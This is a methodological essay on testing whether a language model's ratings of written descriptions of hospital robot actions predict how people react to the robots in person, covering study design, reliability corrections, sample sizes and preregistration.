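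Reports from places where delivery robots are common suggest that habits do change, though not always in the same direction. Brown and colleagues cite research from Tallinn, where passers-by freed robots stuck in the snow soon after the robots were introduced, partly because they looked cute. *Hello, I'm Delivering* describes people who kept their distance from each other but often not from the robots. In one district, pedestrians casually opened the food compartments of parked robots while waiting for their orders. In the laboratory, by contrast, people stopped an approaching humanoid more than half a meter away. Familiarity could explain this difference, but so could the robots' size and shape, or that some of them were parked.

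Dobrosovestnova, Vetter and Weiss (2024) interviewed 20 passers-by and vendors who had experienced delivery robots in their communities. They argue that standard models of technology acceptance focus on individuals' thoughts and behavior and neglect how acceptance develops over time and within a community. A vignette study has the same limitation because each participant typically judges a single imagined encounter on their own.

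People in the same building also have very different amounts of experience with a robot. At the airport, a passenger might pass the cleaning robot once on the way to a gate, while the cleaners work beside it every day and sometimes clean again where it has already been. "A robot mops the floor of a departure hall" describes the same action for both groups, but a survey of travelers would be a poor way to find out whether the cleaners will keep switching it on.

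## Studies that could test whether text agreement predicts acceptance

Researchers could use a single set of robot actions to test whether text agreement predicts acceptance on video and in person. A model and a group of readers would rate written descriptions of the actions, a second group would watch the robot perform them on video, and a third would meet the robot. Earlier studies have used each of these methods, but with different actions, questions and participants, so researchers can't combine their results to answer this question.

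### Choosing the actions

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether it can rely on a model's ratings for its delivery robots. Researchers would list what the robots might do (wait, overtake, enter a room, ask someone to move), where, and near whom, then draw 80 combinations at random. The list should contain options a robot might really choose between, because any model would score well on a set that ranges from polite waiting to blocking an emergency exit.

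The robot needs to perform each action in at least two ways, since researchers can't measure the effect of manner from one. These should use only speeds, distances and signals that the hospital would allow. If researchers compare a very considerate version with a reckless one, manner will seem more important than it is in practice.

Everyone who sees an execution should see the same movement. Hauser and colleagues did this for their videos by recording the robot's motion once and replaying it while they added other behaviors, such as speech. Replay only works for actions in which the robot doesn't have to respond to the person. For the others, researchers would have to log what the robot did each time.

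The descriptions in the 16-video experiment gave away the outcome. To avoid this, someone who hasn't seen the executions should write the descriptions from the robot's plan. A longer version of each description could add the speed, distance and signals of one execution. Comparing ratings of the short and long versions would show how much words can convey about the way the robot carries out its plan.

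### Collecting the ratings

Studies should draw participants from one pool and randomly assign each to read about the robot, watch it or meet it. Using the same participants for all three would require fewer people, but they would remember their earlier answers.

Seeing several versions of something also changes how people judge it. Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Arndt and colleagues (2025), in *Within, Between, Forced Choice, or Likert Scale?*, asked people to identify emotions on the faces of three robots and a computer-generated human. People who saw one picture were right 48% of the time and people who saw six were right 64%, probably in part because they could compare the faces and rule out answers they had already used. The answer format also mattered among people who saw one picture, since 64% were right when they chose from a list but only 30% when they described the picture in their own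 words.

In the robot test, no one should see both executions of an action. The readers, viewers, live participants and model should all answer the same question on the same scale, for example how appropriate it is for the robot to do this, from 0 to 9.

If 160 live participants each met the robot in eight different actions, they would give 1,280 ratings, or eight for each of the 160 executions. Researchers could order the encounters so that each execution comes first for exactly one participant, then check whether people's first ratings differ from their later ones.

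Researchers would also record behavior before each rating. Cameras can capture whether people step back, and participants could tell the robot to stop. After the last encounter, the robot could ask for help with a door. The room has to be wide enough for people to ignore the robot. Knowing they can stop the robot might make people more tolerant of it, so researchers could tell only a random half of participants in advance.

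Eight people are too few to measure behavior for a single execution. If two of the eight step back, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of people who would step back runs from 3% to 65%. Researchers could still analyze all 1,280 encounters together to find out whether people step back more often from poorly rated executions.

### How many times to ask the model

A model's rating can change with the wording of the prompt, and repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal this. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates the problem with artificial data that imitate three models rating how appropriate 120 written requests are. Agreement between repeated ratings from one model with one prompt was 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement. But when Kishore counted differences between prompts and models as error, the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74.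 Five repetitions raised reliability to 0.78, whereas four ratings from two models with two prompts each raised it to 0.88.

The figures illustrate a method and do not measure how much real models vary. If the hospital has already chosen a model, researchers should use only that model and vary the prompt. They should also reword the descriptions because, according to *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), a change that leaves people's performance the same can still alter a model's.

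Kishore also deliberately made the artificial ratings reward longer requests more than human raters did. The usual checks of reliability and agreement with people didn't detect this flaw. Models might similarly prefer longer descriptions of robots, which would be a particular problem when researchers compare the short and long descriptions. Researchers could test for this by adding irrelevant details, such as the color of the corridor walls, to some of the short descriptions.

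### Registering the predictions

The researchers should deposit the model's ratings in a public registry before the first live session. Otherwise they could try dozens of prompts and report the one that happens to fit the live data. They should also fix the model, persona, prompt phrasing, order of options and response format in advance, because *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) cites evidence that simulated answers depend on all of these.

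*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that researchers commit to their prompts and analysis before the model they will use is released. Its template includes rules for selecting the model and handling unusable answers, and sets a rate of unusable answers above which researchers move on to the next model. A robotics team could develop its prompts with a current model and use the next release for the registered predictions, as long as the team collects those predictions before the live sessions.

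Registration has worked in a related case. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) registered predictions of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in real use. The team revised these after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. They later found errors, including an earlier model's rate, registered as 74 incidents per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7. Because the original figures were public, the team could report the initial, revised and corrected results side by side.

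Forecasts of human experiments are also becoming common. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) compares AI forecasts with 3,068 results from 39 papers on registered studies and suggests that fuller descriptions of a study may help the forecasts. This is another reason to register separate predictions for the short and long descriptions of each robot action.

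### Three comparisons

The correlation between the model's text ratings and the live ratings is the most direct answer to the hospital's question, but it is hard to interpret without also knowing the correlation between the readers' ratings and the live ratings. Suppose the model's correlation is 0.50. If the readers' is also 0.50, the model does as well as people can with the same sentences. If the readers' is 0.80, the model is missing something that the sentences contain.

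Researchers also need the between-description share, because its square root is the highest correlation any rating of the short descriptions can reach. Estimating it takes some care. Suppose that with unlimited raters, the live ratings would have a variance of 3 between actions and 1 between executions of the same action. The true share is then 0.75, and the ceiling is 0.87. Suppose also that different people's ratings of the same execution have a variance of 4.

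1. The average of eight ratings still contains some chance variation, with a variance of 4/8 = 0.5. The averages for single executions therefore have a total variance of 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5.
2. The average for an action combines two executions and 16 ratings. These averages have a variance of 3 + 1/2 + 4/16 = 3.75.
3. Dividing 3.75 by 4.5 gives a share of 0.83, which is too high. Some of the variation between the action averages comes from which two executions the researchers chose and which people rated them.

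The statistical model that Kishore uses to separate the effects of prompts and models can avoid this error. Here it would separate the effects of actions, executions and people.

### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Chance variation among raters also lowers the correlations, which makes both the model and the readers look worse than they are. The standard correction, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, is:

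corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the text ratings × reliability of the live ratings)

The reliability of a set of averages is the share of their variance that would remain if the number of raters were unlimited. In the example, the live ratings have a reliability of 4/4.5, or 0.89. If the model's ratings have a reliability of 0.94 and the observed correlation is 0.60, the corrected correlation is 0.60/√(0.94 × 0.89), or 0.66.

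The observed correlation is then the product of three numbers, each with a different remedy:

- 0.91 for chance variation in the ratings, which more raters and prompts would reduce;
- 0.87 for the ceiling, which more detailed descriptions might raise;
- 0.76 for the match between the model's ratings and people's live ratings of the actions, averaged over executions, which a better model might improve.

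Researchers could easily misuse the correction by estimating the reliability of the live ratings from a comparison of people's ratings of one execution with their ratings of the other. This would treat differences in manner as error and raise the corrected correlation to 0.76. That figure describes how well the model predicts ratings averaged over all executions, rather than ratings of any single execution a robot performs.

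Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, shows that a widely used confidence interval does not account for error in the estimated reliabilities and can be much too narrow. In one of Moss's examples, two questionnaires correlate at 0.60 and each has an estimated reliability of 0.5, all based on samples of 100. The corrected correlation would be 1.2, which is impossible. The usual interval starts at 0.95, while Moss's starts at 0.84. When the raw data are available, Moss recommends other methods and notes that intervals based on repeatedly resampling the data have performed well.

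### Why 20 actions are not enough

The precision of a correlation between text and live ratings depends heavily on the number of actions. For an observed correlation r of 0.60, the usual 95% confidence interval works out as follows, using one execution of each action:

1. Convert r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which varies in a more regular way from sample to sample. For 0.60, z is 0.693.
2. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of actions. This is 0.243 for 20 actions and 0.114 for 80.
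3. Go 1.96 standard errors up and down from 0.693, and convert the two results back to correlations.

With 20 actions, the interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.82, so the text might be a nearly useless predictor of acceptance or a very good one. With 80 actions, it runs from 0.44 to 0.72. Including the second execution of each action would narrow the interval somewhat, but two executions with the same description don't count as two independent actions.

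A researcher who used all 1,280 live ratings as n would get an interval of 0.56 to 0.63, which is far too narrow. This mistake is common, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that naive standard errors can be too small by a factor of three or more.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, point out the same problem in brain imaging, where most studies use a small set of words or faces but draw conclusions about words or faces in general. In simulations with moderate differences between stimuli, they compared the usual analysis with one that accounts for those differences. Accounting for them made the standardized effects 17% smaller with 16 people and 64 stimuli, and 67% smaller with 64 people and 16 stimuli. Adding people without adding stimuli thus makes the usual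 analysis more misleading.

The hospital's researchers could divide the same 1,280 live ratings among 20 actions, with 32 people rating each execution. This would raise the reliability of the live ratings from 0.89 to 0.97, but the interval around the corrected correlation of 0.66 would run from 0.30 to 0.85 even if the ratings were perfectly reliable. With 80 actions and eight people rating each execution, the interval is 0.48 to 0.79, and slightly wider after allowing for uncertainty in the reliabilities.

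The comparison between the model and the readers is more precise because both rate the same actions. If the model's ratings and the readers' ratings each correlate at about 0.60 with the live ratings, and at 0.90 with each other, 80 actions are enough to estimate the difference between their correlations with the live ratings to within about 0.08. With 20 actions, the margin is 0.15.

Twenty actions can be enough to estimate the average difference between text and live ratings. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the estimate will be accurate to within about 0.7 points. A hospital that only wants to know whether its text ratings are generally too generous could therefore run a much smaller study.

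### Cheaper designs

Researchers who already run live sessions can record them from the participant's position, as Tsoi and colleagues did, and have ten other people instead of one rate each recording.

The sessions could take place outside a laboratory. *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (2026) reports 131 recorded sessions with customers in a Japanese drugstore, where an operator controlled a small tabletop robot for 32 hours over six days. The researchers kept 62 sessions after excluding large groups and sessions with preschool children. Robot tests in hospitals would lose recordings for similar reasons, even though hospital robots also meet children and groups.

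First-person video without any live sessions is the cheapest way to estimate the between-description share. If 160 people online each rate 20 of the 160 clips, every clip gets 20 ratings. The result would apply only to people watching video, but a low share would be a strong warning that text agreement may not predict acceptance in person. People in the room also hear the motors and feel how close the robot is, so if viewers' ratings depend mostly on the robot's manner, theirs are unlikely to depend on it less.

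*Interactive Vignettes* (Lee, Sakashita and colleagues, 2021) proposes a design between a video and a live encounter, in which the vignette changes in response to what the participant does. In its example, 87 people played tic-tac-toe online with a simulated robot arm and could move around the virtual room. They were told that a human teammate was controlling the robot. They found this supposed teammate warmer and more responsive when the robot followed their position and reacted to the results of the game.

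The software recorded every participant's path. Most people stayed to the left of the game board, because the robot was on the right. Everyone started facing away from the robot, so the researchers could identify people who never turned around to play.

Participants in a norm test could back away from the robot or stop it before rating it, which would measure behavior cheaply. Lee and colleagues paid $6 for about 25 minutes, so 160 people would cost less than $1,000. But backing away with a keyboard takes no effort, and nobody fears a collision with a simulated arm, so these movements may reflect what people think of the robot more than what they would do with a real one.

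Virtual reality makes distances easier to judge and lets researchers test speeds that would be dangerous with a real robot. People can also judge an identical path from several positions, as Agrawal and colleagues showed. In *More than just a Tool* (2024), 12 employees of a Honda research institute walked on a treadmill through a virtual city with delivery robots for about 40 minutes. Researchers then interviewed them while showing them recordings of their sessions. Twelve participants are far too few to estimate a correlation, but similar interviews could reveal why someone gave a rating, for example because the robot was too close or came from behind.

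Questioning passers-by is the only one of these designs in which people meet the robot without knowing about the study. In *Peek into the `White-Box'*, researchers staged a delivery robot stuck in front of a puddle. Passers-by, alone or in groups, helped it 29 times in 15.5 hours. The traffic counts imply that about 13,000 people walked past, so the robot got help about once for every 450 people.

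The researchers interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot but left. Nine hadn't realized it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew it needed help but didn't intervene, mostly because they saw it as someone else's property or felt unqualified. A camera would have recorded the same behavior for all 21. Interviews can separate these reasons, but a study that gets so few responses in two days of operation couldn't cover 80 actions.

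### From one test to other robots

A good result in one hospital would tempt developers to use the same model for other robots and buildings without testing it again. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines this reasoning, in which researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and then use it in place of people in a related one. The paper describes two conditions under which this is safe.

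A model may match people's judgments of a scenario because its training data included the results, so agreement on that scenario doesn't show that the model will match people on new ones. Companies rarely publish the training data of their best models, so outsiders usually can't check whether a scenario was included.

The other condition is that substituting the model's answers for people's leaves the quantity under study unchanged. Small errors can violate this condition if they are related to what the researchers are comparing. Suppose people rate robots that announce themselves at 6.0 on average and silent ones at 5.5. If a model rates the first group half a point too low and the second half a point too high, its average error is zero, but it rates the silent robots higher. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labeled 90% of cases correctly, but an analysis based on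 its labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

If the 80 actions are drawn at random from a defined list, the model's accuracy on them is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if it has memorized some of the scenarios from its training data. The estimate doesn't extend to actions outside the list, to a heavier robot or to patients in another country.

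For new settings, Hullman and colleagues recommend combining the model's ratings with a smaller number of human ratings. Suppose the model rates 1,000 possible actions at 6.1 on average. On a random sample of 80 of them, the model averages 6.0, while people who meet the robot average 5.2. The model's ratings are 0.8 points too high on this sample, so subtracting 0.8 from 6.1 gives a corrected average of 5.3 for all 1,000 actions. This method works even if the model is badly biased, because the human ratings are used to measure the bias.

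The gain in precision has been modest so far. In one cited study, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones improved precision by at most as much as adding 1,275 people would have. The method also corrects averages, and a robot can't tell from a correct average which of two particular actions to choose.

Hullman and colleagues see less risk in using models to decide what to test with people. For example, a developer could have a model rate 50 ways of asking someone to move and try out only the best five. This can produce false leads, though. In a comparison with 156 published experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that hadn't been significant in people. A model's ratings might therefore show important differences between robot phrases that people would find equally polite.

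### Objections to the live test

The most obvious objection to a test with 160 live participants is the number of people and the time it needs. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a review, reports a median of 23 participants in studies where people met a robot and 30 in video studies. The test would therefore be about seven times the size of the median live study. At one hour per person, it would take four 40-hour weeks, plus the time to program 160 executions. That is a lot of work for one laboratory, but several laboratories could manage it together, as could a company about to put thousands of robots into hospitals.

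Fischer (2020), in *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, objects to large controlled experiments with robots. The commentary responds to a guide whose example study has 64 participants per condition. Fischer points out that many workplaces have fewer employees than that and that a school class has only 20 to 30 children, so this standard would nearly rule out studies in real settings. In the laboratory, it would favor volunteers who like new technology, feel safe and have nothing else to do. Fischer compares such experiments to finding a protein that stops a virus in a petri dish, which is important but doesn't show that a treatment works in a patient.

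The hospital test partly avoids the problem of participant numbers, because its precision comes mainly from the 80 actions and each execution needs only eight people. Fischer's other points still apply. Volunteers who have come to see a robot may forgive a blocked doorway more easily than a nurse who is late for a patient would. People also work out what a robot's behavior means over the course of an encounter, and eight short scenes interrupt this. Researchers could repeat 20 of the actions on a working ward, which would be too few for a precise correlation but enough to find out whether staff are generally stricter than volunteers.

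Safety restrictions bias the test in favor of text. An ethics board won't let a heavy robot brush against patients, so the test will leave out the worst executions. The remaining executions of each action will be more alike, which raises the share of variance between descriptions and makes written descriptions look more adequate than they are. Researchers could estimate the size of this bias by adding the dangerous executions in virtual reality.

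If an operator secretly controls the robot, people may be judging the operator's skill, and they may also notice that someone is controlling it. In *Peek into the `White-Box'*, some passers-by looked around for whoever was in charge, and a few spotted the operators during a pilot run. Replaying recorded movements avoids differences in the operator's skill, but the movements are smoother than those of a robot that has to find its own way. If the hospital wants to know about a particular product, the robot should run its own software, with any hesitations left in.

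Novelty is harder to deal with, because people's first reactions may not last. Hümmer and colleagues let participants touch and move their robot arm before the task, and 40% of the laboratory group had worked with robots before. The researchers suspect this is partly why people felt as safe next to the real arm as with the simulated one. Such a short introduction would make the hospital's participants more like regular staff, but less like visitors. It would be better to invite some participants back after the robots have worked in their building for a month, and compare the model's ratings with both sets of answers.

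### Results for and against relying on text

The main comparisons are most informative when read together. The table gives four invented outcomes. The correlations are corrected for unreliable ratings, and each live rating is of a single execution.

| Model and live ratings | Readers and live ratings | Between-description share | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | The descriptions contain most of what people judge, and the model uses them as well as readers do |
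| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | The model misses something that readers get from the same sentences |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | People react mainly to manner, which the descriptions leave out |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | People judge the actions themselves differently when they meet the robot |

Only the outcome with two correlations of 0.85 would support using the model's text ratings to choose actions. If readers do much better than the current model, a better model could help. If the share is 0.30, no model could exceed 0.55 with the short descriptions, and developers would need longer descriptions, video or live tests. If the share is high but readers also do badly, the choice of test depends on the video ratings. Developers could test their robots on video if these match the live ratings, but people would have to meet the robot if they match the text ratings instead.

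The researchers should decide in advance what counts as a match. They could count the model as being as good as the readers if its correlation with the live ratings is at most 0.10 lower than theirs. If the two correlations turn out equal, 80 actions are just enough to rule out a difference that large. The researchers should also register how often the model has to be right about pairs of actions the robot would really choose between. A model with a correlation of 0.85 could still do little better than chance on whether to wait or ask someone to move.

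A hospital that lets its robots act whenever an action's rating reaches a threshold also needs to know whether the difference between text and live ratings is about the same for all actions, because moving the threshold corrects only a constant difference.

If the behavioral data show that people step back from highly rated executions as often as from poorly rated ones, even accurate predictions of live ratings would be a poor guide to how people behave in the corridor. The researchers would then have to ask participants why they moved, since some may have stepped back out of politeness to let the robot through.
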